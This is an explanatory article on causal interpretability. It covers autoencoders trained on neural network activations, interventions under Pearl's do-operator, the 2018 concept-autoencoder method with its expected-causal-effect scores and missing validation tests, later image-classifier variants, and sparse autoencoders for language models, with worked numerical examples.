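# Explaining Neural Networks with Autoencoders over Their Activations, and Testing the Explanations by Intervention

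## What it means to explain a network's decision causally

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One family of methods trains a second model, an autoencoder, on the numbers a network computes internally. These methods then treat the units the autoencoder learns as variables and work out which of them caused a given output. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built an early version for image classifiers. Later groups applied a variant, the sparse autoencoder, to language models. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this variant reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024.

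### Layers, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. A typical layer takes the vector of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a table of weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The vector that a layer produces for one particular input is the activation at that layer. With $a_0$ for the input and $f_\ell$ for layer number $\ell$,

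$$a_\ell = f_\ell(a_{\ell-1}),$$

and the last vector in the chain is the output: probabilities over labels for an image classifier, probabilities over the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model. Training sets the weights, which then stay as they are. The activations differ from input to input. A neuron is a single entry of an activation, at a layer where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately.

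Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for every token position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that later work adopted. Each position has a running sum, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. One block of a transformer consists of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If we leave out a rescaling step, the block computes

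$$a'_\ell = a_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(a_{\ell-1}), \qquad a_\ell = a'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added, and an analyst can split it into those contributions.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and a head adds to position $t$ the vector

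$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, a_s ,$$

where $s$ runs over the positions from which the head may draw. The weights $A_{t,s}$ fix how much comes from each position, and the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector at $t$ with a "key" vector at $s$. The matrices $W_O W_V$ fix what the head carries over. So where the information comes from and what the head moves are separate matters, and if an analyst freezes the weights $A$, the rest of the head is a linear function of the stream.

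An MLP layer processes each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 a' + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 a' + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions that carry their outputs by 100 to one.

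### Seeing a unit and setting it

Harradon and colleagues hold that asking for an explanation means asking for causes. Someone who asks why a classifier reported a pedestrian wants to know what would have to change for the report to change. The answer "because there was a head in the picture" implies that the probability of the report would have been different without the head. Correlations in records of the network running on ordinary inputs, however strong, cannot establish this by themselves.

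Take 1,000 images, half of which contain a human head. One unit inside the classifier is active on 90% of the images with a head and on 10% of the others. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" at the same two rates. Later layers use the unit only for another label, say "hat", so it has no influence on the pedestrian output. The counts come out like this:

| Head in image | Unit | Images | Labelled "pedestrian" |
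|---|---|---|---|
| yes | active | 450 | 405 |
| yes | inactive | 50 | 45 |
| no | active | 50 | 5 |
| no | inactive | 450 | 45 |

Of the 500 images on which the unit is active, 410 (82%) get the label. Of the 500 on which it is inactive, 90 (18%) do. The correlation coefficient is 0.64, so from these records alone the unit looks like a likely cause. If the unit is forced on for all 1,000 images and the rest of the network runs as before, 500 images get the label. The same 500 get it if the unit is forced off, so the unit does not affect which of these images get the label.

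The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. A causal graph over variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gives each variable a set of parents, $pa_i$, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i).$$

The intervention $do(x_i = x_i')$ cuts the arrows into $x_i$. It deletes the factor for $x_i$, fixes the variable at $x_i'$, and leaves all other factors alone. In the example, write $h$ for the head, $u$ for the unit and $y$ for the label. The head is the only parent of both the others, so seeing and setting give

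$$P(y \mid u{=}1) = \sum_h P(h \mid u{=}1)\,P(y \mid h) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

$$P(y \mid do(u{=}1)) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(y \mid h) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

An active unit is evidence of a head, so in the first line the share of images with heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Switching the unit on by hand does not change which images contain heads, so the share stays at 0.5. The share is also 0.5 under $do(u{=}0)$, so the intervention has zero effect on it.

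Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem in language models. The activation at some layer may predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request, but only because earlier layers encode another concept that drives both the activation and the refusal. In that case, the accurate prediction doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the activation. Joshi and colleagues sort such questions on Pearl's causal ladder, where evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung is association (does this activation go with refusal?), the next is intervention (does changing it change how often the model refuses?), and the highest is the counterfactual (on this prompt, which the model in fact answered, what change would have made it refuse?).

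An experimenter can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single number altered, which no doctor can do with a patient. Even so, Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because such a claim has to specify which other variables stay fixed.

### A complete causal model that nobody can read

A neural network's causal graph can be read from its weights, whereas in most sciences researchers have to discover the graph. Each neuron is a variable, its parents are the neurons that feed into it, and the weights determine how its value depends on theirs. Anyone can therefore set any neuron to any value and compute the exact effect by running the rest of the network.

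Harradon and colleagues call this neuron-level model technically correct but a poor explanation. It may be true that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian, yet knowing this may not help a reader understand the detection. The model also has no variable for "head" that a user could intervene on to find out what the head contributed.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) puts the general point in terms of compression. People can understand the few screens of code that define and train an image classifier. After training, they also have every weight and elementary operation, but nobody has a shorter description of how the network tells a cat from a dog. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go. Lillicrap and Kording report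 that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, can't readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed networks are unreadable.

Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network may have no short description, because much of what it encodes is detail about a complicated world. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and one is red in a famous song, and these facts don't follow from anything simpler. If they are right, a readable account of everything a network does may be impossible. A single decision may still be easier to explain, because it may depend on only a little of what the network has learned. Lillicrap and Kording also say someone may yet find an "intermediate language" between weights and behaviour, and the features of an autoencoder are a candidate for its vocabulary.

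The variables of such a language must be readable, and they must remain causes. Harradon and colleagues give two conditions for the second requirement. A model stated in concepts should give the same joint distribution over the network's inputs and outputs as the neuron-level model, and it should respond in the same way when someone changes the input. These conditions are sensible, but they cover only the network's inputs and outputs. A set of concepts could meet both and still mislead about what happens when someone sets a concept inside the network, so the effects of setting concepts need a separate experiment.

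### Why neurons make poor variables

Neurons are the obvious candidates for readable variables, and some are suitable. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Manipulating it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Researchers have found neurons in image models that come close to this ideal, but such neurons are rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

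Such a neuron is called polysemantic. It is hard to describe, and experiments on it are hard to interpret. If an experimenter sets it to zero and the output changes, the change may come from losing information about dates or about cities. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the neuron confounds the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes. The intervention is well defined, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one concept.

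A leading explanation of why neurons behave like this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks encode more properties of their inputs than they have dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, some neurons must then serve several properties. A network could still keep the properties apart because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The network can give each property its own direction among these, with some interference, meaning that when one property is present, others appear faintly present too. The interference does little harm if the properties are sparse, so that few of them are present at once.

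Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a model to store five properties of differing importance in two dimensions and to recover them through a ReLU. When the properties were usually present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each property absent from 80% of the inputs), it stored four in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as errors unless the model offsets them.

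How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis in 2026. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since other researchers have produced them in networks with enough neurons for every property. For choosing variables, the cause matters less than whether the readable directions run across many neurons. If they do, a method has to find those directions.

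An autoencoder is a tool for that search. It is a model trained to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code: an encoder $E$ turns an activation $a$ into the code, and a decoder $D$ turns the code into an approximation $\hat a = D(E(a))$. Copying would be trivial without a restriction on the code, so the designer requires the code to be small, or requires most of its entries to be zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. In the simplest designs the decoder is a weighted sum,

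$$\hat a = b + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_m d_m ,$$

with a constant vector $b$. Each term is a feature. Its direction $d_i$ is the same for all inputs, and its coefficient $c_i$ depends on the input and is zero when the feature is inactive. The remainder $a - \hat a$ is the reconstruction error. To intervene, an experimenter encodes an activation, changes one coefficient, decodes, and lets the network continue from the altered activation. The do-operator then acts on a feature instead of a neuron, and a person may be able to say what the feature responds to.

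### Three claims

The weakest claim an explanation of this kind can make is that its features add up to approximately the original activation. Training aims at this directly, so the claim is easy to check. But accurate reconstruction is little evidence about causes, because many different sets of features can reconstruct an activation equally well. For example, $(3, 1) = 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)$, but also $(3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, -1)$. Setting the first coefficient to zero leaves $(0, 1)$ in the first case and $(1, -1)$ in the second, and the network may respond to these quite differently. Joshi and colleagues state the general result that the encoder can remix the code in any invertible way without changing the reconstruction, as long as the decoder undoes the remixing. A preference for sparse codes rules out some of these alternatives, but in their view several different sparse codes can still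 score about equally well.

A stronger explanation predicts how the output will change if someone removes a feature, amplifies it, or replaces its value. Experimenters can test the explanation by making these changes. If the predictions hold, the explanation reaches the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, intervention, but only for the inputs and kinds of change they tried.

The boldest claim is that the explanation describes the natural computation, meaning what the network does when nobody intervenes. Correct predictions about interventions do not establish this. Suppose that adding a large multiple of some direction to the residual stream reliably makes a model refuse requests. The direction may still mix several concepts, or adding it may cause refusal through a mechanism that plays no part when the model refuses without intervention. Barez and colleagues add that a model may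 encode refusal across many layers and components, of which one effective direction captures only a part. Conversely, removing a feature that contributes to the output on ordinary inputs may have no effect, because other components compensate for the loss.

The third claim needs several kinds of evidence. Joshi and colleagues ask whether the direction works on new kinds of input, whether it affects only the concept in question, and, ideally, whether interventions on it combine with the rest of the computation as a simpler causal model predicts. This last test is called causal abstraction.

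In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the reported method supports. They judged the claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so some of that gap is probably due to loose wording rather than a deeper mistake.

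## Concept autoencoders and a Bayesian network: the 2018 method

Harradon and colleagues worked at Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through a programme on explainable AI. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but it had most of the parts of later methods for language models, including learned features, interventions on them, a causal graph and a ranking of causes.

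The experimenter first trains autoencoders at several depths of a classifier, then switches the learned features off at random, records what happens later in the classifier, and fits a Bayesian network to the records. A Bayesian network is a causal graph in which every variable has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Finally, the experimenter queries the Bayesian network for the features with the largest effect on the label.

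### What the concepts have to preserve

The paper's two conditions on a concept-level model, which the previous section gave in words, can be written with $I$ for the classifier's inputs, $O$ for its outputs, $R$ for its neurons and $C$ for the concepts:

$$\int P(O, I, R)\,dR = \int P(O, I, C)\,dC,$$

$$P_R(O, I \mid do(I = i')) = P_C(O, I \mid do(I = i')).$$

The integrals sum over each model's internal variables, leaving only the inputs and outputs to compare. The subscripts in the second line stand for the neuron-level and concept-level models.

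Many sets of concepts can meet both conditions, because applying an invertible transformation to the activations doesn't change the classifier's output if a later step reverses it. Harradon and colleagues conclude that the network's own activations have no special status and that an analyst may as well choose the most readable representation.

They therefore also require the concepts to be readable. There should be few concepts, and each should respond to a connected area of the image with consistent visual content. Together, the concepts should keep all the information the classifier needs.

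### Training the autoencoders

*Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) had earlier used autoencoders with similar aims. For each of 200 species, a separate autoencoder compressed the 4,096 numbers in one late layer of a bird classifier into five features. A weighted sum of the five features had to reproduce the classifier's score for that species. The encoder could have met this requirement by copying the score into one feature, so the decoder also had to reconstruct the layer.

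The autoencoder had to reconstruct only part of the layer, since most of the layer has nothing to do with any one species. If $Q_k$ is the average squared error on entry $k$, the penalty is $\log(1 + qQ_k)$, where $q$ is a positive constant. This grows slowly once the error is large, so the autoencoder can reconstruct some entries poorly with little added penalty. The word "sparse" in the method's name refers to this partial reconstruction, whereas in later sparse autoencoders it refers to how few features are active. A third term pushes the five features to vary independently.

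Qi and colleagues substituted the reproduced score for the original one and found that the predicted species stayed the same on 99.99% of test images. With an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the layer, it stayed the same on 69.28%, so an autoencoder can optimise reconstruction and still lose information the classifier uses. They also masked images so that only the regions highlighted by the five features remained, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 84%. This was an intervention on the image, but they did not change a feature inside the network to see how the classifier responded.

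Harradon and colleagues changed this design by training autoencoders at several layers and replacing the weighted sum with the rest of the classifier. These layers are convolutional, so an activation is a stack of grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The encoder turns this stack into a new one in which each grid is a concept. A feature's coefficient is therefore a small image instead of a single number.

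With $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the decoder and $r$ for the layers that follow, the two reconstruction losses for an activation $a$ are

$$L_{\text{shallow}} = \lVert D(E(a)) - a \rVert_1, \qquad L_{\text{deep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(r(a)\,\Vert\, r(D(E(a)))\big).$$

The shallow loss adds up the absolute errors in the activation. The deep loss is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the classifier's output probabilities with and without the autoencoder.

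The shallow and deep losses can rank reconstructions differently. Suppose an activation is $(3, 1)$ and the later layers use only the second number, $a_2$, to compute a pedestrian probability of $1/(1 + e^{2 - 4a_2})$, which is 0.88 here. Reconstructing the activation as $(2, 1)$ gives a shallow loss of 1 and a deep loss of 0, because the probability doesn't change. Reconstructing it as $(3, 0.5)$ gives a shallow loss of only 0.5, but the probability falls to 0.5 and the deep loss is 0.33.

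An "interpretability" loss is added to these. It combines a sparsity term, a cross-entropy term and a total-variation term, which together encourage smooth and independent concept images. The full objective is

$$L = \lambda_{\text{shallow}} L_{\text{shallow}} + \lambda_{\text{deep}} L_{\text{deep}} + \lambda_{\text{interpretability}} L_{\text{interpretability}},$$

with $\lambda_{\text{deep}}$ much larger than $\lambda_{\text{shallow}}$. Harradon and colleagues argue that this leaves the autoencoder free to alter an activation slightly if the result is more readable and the classification survives. They set the weights by looking at the results and changing them by factors of 10 until the output "seemed reasonable", which took one or two rounds per dataset. Their own judgement of what looked readable therefore influenced the concepts from the start.

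Researchers later used a loss on the network's output again when they trained sparse autoencoders end to end. This kind of loss has a drawback in both settings. The deep loss depends only on the final probabilities, so the altered activation may lead to the right label through computations that the classifier does not use on the original activation.

The experimenter trains the shallowest autoencoder, inserts it into the classifier, trains the next one on the resulting activations, and continues to the deepest. Each encoder and each decoder has three convolutional layers. These extra layers make one of the paper's examples hard to interpret. A concept from the shallowest autoencoder in the bird classifier appears to pick out heads, although early layers usually detect simple things such as edges. The classifier may represent heads that early, or the encoder's three layers may be enough to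 detect them from simpler features.

### Switching concepts off at random

Harradon and colleagues prefer to intervene on the code because the entries of an activation are correlated in complicated ways. Changing one entry directly may create an activation that no image could produce, and the classifier's response to it may be misleading. They expect the autoencoder to have learned these correlations, so an activation decoded from an edited code should still resemble those the later layers normally receive.

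They expect this but report no test of it. It would follow if the concepts were independent, since any combination of them would then be plausible. But heads and bodies tend to occur together, so a code with the head removed and the body left in place may be unlike any in the decoder's training data. Later evidence on unrealistic activations, discussed with the newer methods, shows that this concern applies beyond this paper.

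The intervention is an ablation, which sets a feature's coefficient to zero, here across the whole concept image. On each run, every concept image is zeroed independently with probability 0.1. Zeroing one at an early layer changes the concepts at later layers, and the experimenter records these changes too. The sparsity loss makes many concept images always zero, and a variance threshold removes them.

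The method then averages each remaining image into one number and puts that number into one of two bins, which we can call "on" and "off". Averaging discards a pattern's location and intensity. A pattern of strength 1 on 5% of the image has the same average as one of strength 0.05 everywhere. Harradon and colleagues say that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under their model. If they compared raw probabilities, this criterion automatically favours fewer bins, because with a single bin the data would have probability 1.

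The shape of the Bayesian network is fixed in advance, so only its probability tables have to be estimated. Every concept at one level has all the concepts at the previous level as parents, and the shallowest concepts depend on the image's class label and any other labels it has. The table for a variable with $m$ two-valued parents has $2^m$ rows, which is 16 rows for four parents and more than a billion for thirty. This is why the method needs pruning and averaging.

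Random ablation is the main strength of this design. Whether a concept is zeroed does not depend on the image, so a difference between ablated and untouched runs cannot come from a common cause, such as the head in the previous section's example.

Zeroing a concept that is already off changes nothing, so not every ablation in the records is informative. If a concept is naturally on in 40% of images, it is recorded as off in 64% of runs: 54% in which it was naturally off and was not zeroed, 6% in which it was already off when the experimenter zeroed it, and 4% in which zeroing turned it off. Only one in sixteen of the "off" records therefore comes from an intervention that changed the concept's value. The paper does not explain how the fit distinguishes these records from the rest. If the two-bin variables leave out something that matters, the runs without an intervention can reintroduce the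 confounding.

The experiment also never turns a concept on. To predict the effect of $do(C = 1)$ on an image without the concept, the fitted network extrapolates from images that had it naturally.

### Expected causal effect

To rank the concepts, Harradon and colleagues define the effect of setting a variable $X_i$ to the value $x_i$ on an outcome $x_j$, given evidence $Z$:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(x_i \to x_j, Z) = P(x_j \mid do(x_i), Z_{X_i}) - P(x_j \mid Z_{X_i}).$$

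Here $Z_{X_i}$ is the part of the evidence that does not lie downstream of $X_i$. The usual measure of a causal effect compares two interventions, such as on and off. This one compares an intervention with leaving the network alone. The expected causal effect is the average over the values that $X_i$ can take, weighted by how probable they are given all the evidence:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Effect}] = \sum_{x_i} P(X_i = x_i \mid Z)\,\mathrm{Effect}(x_i \to x_j, Z).$$

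Consider a concept $C$ with $P(C{=}1) = 0.4$. If someone switches it on, the classifier outputs $y$, "pedestrian", with probability 0.9, and if someone switches it off, with probability 0.5. Suppose that nothing confounds the two. Then without an intervention $P(y) = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$, so switching the concept on has an effect of $+0.24$ and switching it off has an effect of $-0.16$. With no evidence, the average is

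$$0.4 \times 0.24 - 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.$$

The concept changes the probability by 40 percentage points, but its expected causal effect is zero. The expected effect is zero for any unconfounded concept, because averaging over the values it naturally takes gives the probability without intervention.

The result changes once $y$ is observed. The output lies downstream of the concept, so it drops out of the two effects, but it still counts in the weights. The concept is now more likely to have been on: $P(C{=}1 \mid y) = 0.36/0.66 \approx 0.545$. The average becomes

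$$0.545 \times 0.24 - 0.455 \times 0.16 \approx 0.058.$$

In general, for an unconfounded two-valued concept with $p = P(C{=}1)$, and with $y$ as the only evidence, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big[P(y \mid do(C{=}1)) - P(y \mid do(C{=}0))\big]^2}{P(y)}.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so if the two probabilities in the example trade places and the concept now makes "pedestrian" less likely, the score is still positive, at 0.052. The factor $p(1-p)$ lowers the score of concepts that are rarely present. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 but a concept that is on in only 1% of images, the score falls from 0.058 to 0.003.

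The paper also has a small inconsistency. It states that once the output is known to be true, every variable has zero effect on the false output. But the printed formula gives $-0.058$ for that effect in the example, because it leaves the output out of the evidence when computing the individual effects.

Even a score without these quirks would not settle which causes to mention. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem while looking back on later work in the same DARPA programme. Druce was also one of the inventors of the 2018 method. The paper describes a philosophers' example in which some flowers die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people consider only the gardener a relevant cause. The paper says it was "far from clear"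 how to rank such alternatives automatically.

### The results, and how to read them

Harradon and colleagues tried the method in three set-ups. They used VGG19, a standard convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, on a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and its 16-layer relative VGG16 on the Inria pedestrian dataset. The third was a small six-layer network of their own, also on pedestrians. They published effect sizes only for VGG16. These are some of the 14 features that they list, averaged over the dataset:

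| Feature | Level | Apparent meaning | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| level4_feat6 | 4 | not given | 0.175 |
| level3_feat3 | 3 | a person's outline | 0.097 |
| level2_feat10 | 2 | not given | 0.057 |
| level1_feat3 | 1 | not given | 0.028 |
| level0_feat27 | 0 (shallowest) | not given | 0.017 |
| level3_feat28 | 3 | feet | 0.0007 |

On one image, the outline feature had an effect of 0.13, the largest of any feature there. Based on the result for feet, the paper suggests that their visibility may not matter much for the classification.

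They don't state what evidence they used to compute the table, and the meaning of the scores depends on it. With no evidence, unconfounded features would all score zero, and any nonzero scores would come from confounding or estimation error. Some confounding is likely, because features at the same level share their parents. With the classifier's output as evidence, the scores would behave roughly like the squared expression above. All 14 published scores are positive, which better fits the use of the output as evidence.

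If that reading is right, 0.175 does not mean that the top feature changes the probability of "pedestrian" by 17.5 points. A feature that is on in 40% of images and raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.95 would score about 0.18. The low score for feet also does not show that feet are unimportant when they are visible. A feature could score that low because it is rarely on, or because the classifier also gets the same information elsewhere.

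The best score at each level also rises steadily with depth, from 0.017 at the shallowest to 0.175 at the deepest. An early feature can affect the output only through every level in between, and each step weakens the connection because values are reduced to two bins. Some increase would therefore appear even if the classifier relied equally on early and late features.

It isn't clear what the top feature is, although it is the strongest cause the method found. The text reports three to four autoencoders per network, and a caption identifies level 3 with the fourth, but the table goes up to level 4, which would imply a fifth autoencoder. Harradon and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or include a picture of the top feature.

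A reimplementation did little to clarify how informative the scores are. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, reused the losses and effect formula and obtained 0.0076 for one feature of VGG19 on birds. They took this as validation, but the 2018 paper gives no figure for birds to compare it with. On a classifier for chest X-rays, five units scored between 0.003 and 0.014 when zeroed. After random masking of 10% of the image, every score shrank by a factor of more than 200, and one became negative. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a real loss of causal importance, but one would also expect it if the score were very sensitive to the experimental setup.

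### The tests that are missing

The paper does not report a check of either of its two conditions. The deep loss comes closest to addressing the first, because it keeps the classifier's output nearly unchanged when an autoencoder is inserted. But the causal model used to answer queries is the Bayesian network, which receives only averaged, binary summaries of the code, and nobody compared its output probabilities with the classifier's. The second condition concerns changes to the input, but the Bayesian network has no variables for pixels. Its closest variables are the image's labels, so it cannot represent most changes to an image.

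Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that checking whether an explanation matches a model's internal computation requires a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the output from the concepts. The 2018 method's Bayesian network was such a surrogate, and testing it would have taken little extra work. The experimenters could have left some combinations of ablations out of the fit, used the network to predict their results, and compared the predictions with the classifier's actual outputs. Without such a test, the effect sizes describe the fitted network, and we don't know how well they describe the classifier.

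There is even less evidence for the concepts' meanings. To interpret a concept, Harradon and colleagues looked up the images whose concept grids were most similar and judged by eye what those images had in common. They did not test whether removing the feet from a photograph reduced the activation of the "feet" feature. They list connecting concepts to detailed labels of the input as future work, including finding which part of a network detects heads.

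Results from the earlier bird autoencoder suggest that such judgements can be wrong. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes a feature that focused on the red patch on the head of male downy woodpeckers and on a different area in females, which lack the patch. The autoencoder had merged two visual properties into one feature, but a person who saw only the neighbours of a male bird would call it a red-patch feature. If some birds of a species have property A, the others have property B, and either is enough to identify the species, then a single feature for "A or B" explains the predictions perfectly and violates none of the training terms.

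The same retrospective warns against measuring explanations by people's trust. In several of the group's studies, simple heatmaps raised users' trust but did not help them predict the network's output, and sometimes made them worse at it. The autoencoder's features gave a better result on a hard task, in which non-experts had to tell apart five similar kinds of seagull. They improved from 56% to 72% when they saw the features. This shows that the features were useful for learning about gulls, which is possible even if the classifier combines them in some other way.

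### Later variants for image classifiers

Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, tested the meanings more directly. They trained an autoencoder with a binary code on a late layer of face classifiers, and a separate network to turn decoded activations into pictures. They intervened by flipping the code, decoding it, and passing the result to the classifier's last layer. This changed the prediction for 98.9% of faces with the smiling classifier, 97.1% with the attractiveness classifier and 92.1% with the big lips classifier.

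When no bits were flipped, the classifier gave the same label to the original and the reconstructed activation in 98.1%, 96.0% and 89.7% of cases respectively. The high flip rates show that the code controls the prediction, but not which bit is responsible for what, because Gat and colleagues do not report the effects of single bits.

To work out what each code meant, they compared the pictures before and after flipping it. Flipping the code for an attractive face produced an older one, and flipping it for a smiling face changed its apparent sex. They then made similar changes to real photographs and ran the classifiers again. In one example, changing the person's skin colour moved the score for big lips between 0.26 and 0.68. They also deliberately biased two smile classifiers, training one on data in which most smiling faces were women's and the other on data in which most were men's. The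 pictures for "smiling" looked feminine with the first classifier and masculine with the second. This is evidence that the pictures can reveal a property the classifier uses, at least when the bias is strong enough to be visible.

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues built a causal graph without an autoencoder, using the neurons themselves as variables. They cut a neuron's outgoing connections, measured the change in the score for one class over many images, and kept the neuron if the change was statistically significant at the 5% level. They worked backwards from the output, cutting only connections that led to neurons already in the graph.

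Ahmad and colleagues also tested their graphs by intervention. In four classifiers of everyday photographs, accuracy on a class dropped sharply when they masked less than 20% of the neurons marked as critical for it. Masking half of the critical neurons removed at most 3.8% of all neurons. So the graphs identify neurons that the classifiers depend on. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs are meant for experts and do not provide high-level concepts that other people could interpret, a problem the autoencoders were supposed to solve.

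In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) worked at a coarser scale with a method called TRACER. It replaces parts of the input with a neutral value, records how the activations change, and merges neighbouring layers into one "causal node" if their activations are similar enough. For one handwritten digit, it reduced eight recorded activations of a classifier to a chain of four nodes. Diallo and colleagues used the redundancy they found to shrink the classifier from 46.8 to 0.27 megabytes, while accuracy fell from 99.64% to 99.48%. However, TRACER intervenes only on the input, and the similarity it measures between layers is an association, not a causal effect. Each node represents one or more neighbouring layers, and the method doesn't identify what concept they encode.

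The later project that Druce and colleagues describe used a separate causal model to explain agents that played video games. The model's inputs were properties of the game that people had chosen in advance, such as the number of enemies, and were no longer taken from inside the network. The variables were therefore readable from the start, but the project no longer tried to find out which ones the network had learned. The explanations still made no sense at first. After much debugging, the team placed the agent in slightly altered versions of its game, and its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule that a causal model could describe.

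## How autoencoders are trained on activations

Autoencoders trained on language models have a simpler design than the 2018 ones, but many more features. The encoder and decoder each have one layer of weights, and a feature's coefficient is a single number instead of a small image. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) started with 46,080 features for the 768 dimensions of the residual stream in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

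The experimenter runs the network on a large body of text and records the activation at one layer for every token. Training on these activations adjusts the autoencoder's weights but not the network's.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The encoder first gives every feature a score. For an activation $a$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$s_i = e_i \cdot a + b_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $b_i$ a constant. A selection rule turns the scores into coefficients $c_i$, most of them zero. The decoder then forms the weighted sum $\hat a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$, as before, which leaves the reconstruction error $a - \hat a$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective as

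$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(c)\big].$$

The first term is the squared error, $\Omega$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The selection rule has to be nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly if they are sparse enough.

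The oldest common rule, a ReLU with an L1 penalty, sets $c_i = \max(s_i, 0)$ and penalises the sum of the coefficients. Braun and colleagues fix the length of every direction at 1 when they use it. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve its coefficients and double the lengths of its directions, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

TopK needs no penalty, because it limits the number of active features directly. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) writes it as

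$$c_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets scores below it to zero.

To see the rules at work, take the activation $x = (3.2, 4.0)$ and three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder vectors are the same as the directions and all constants are zero. The scores are then

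$$s_1 = 3.2, \qquad s_2 = 4.0, \qquad s_3 = 0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.8 \times 4.0 = 5.12.$$

TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the third feature. The decoder returns $5.12 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.072, 4.096)$, which leaves an error of

$$(3.2, 4.0) - (3.072, 4.096) = (0.128, -0.096).$$

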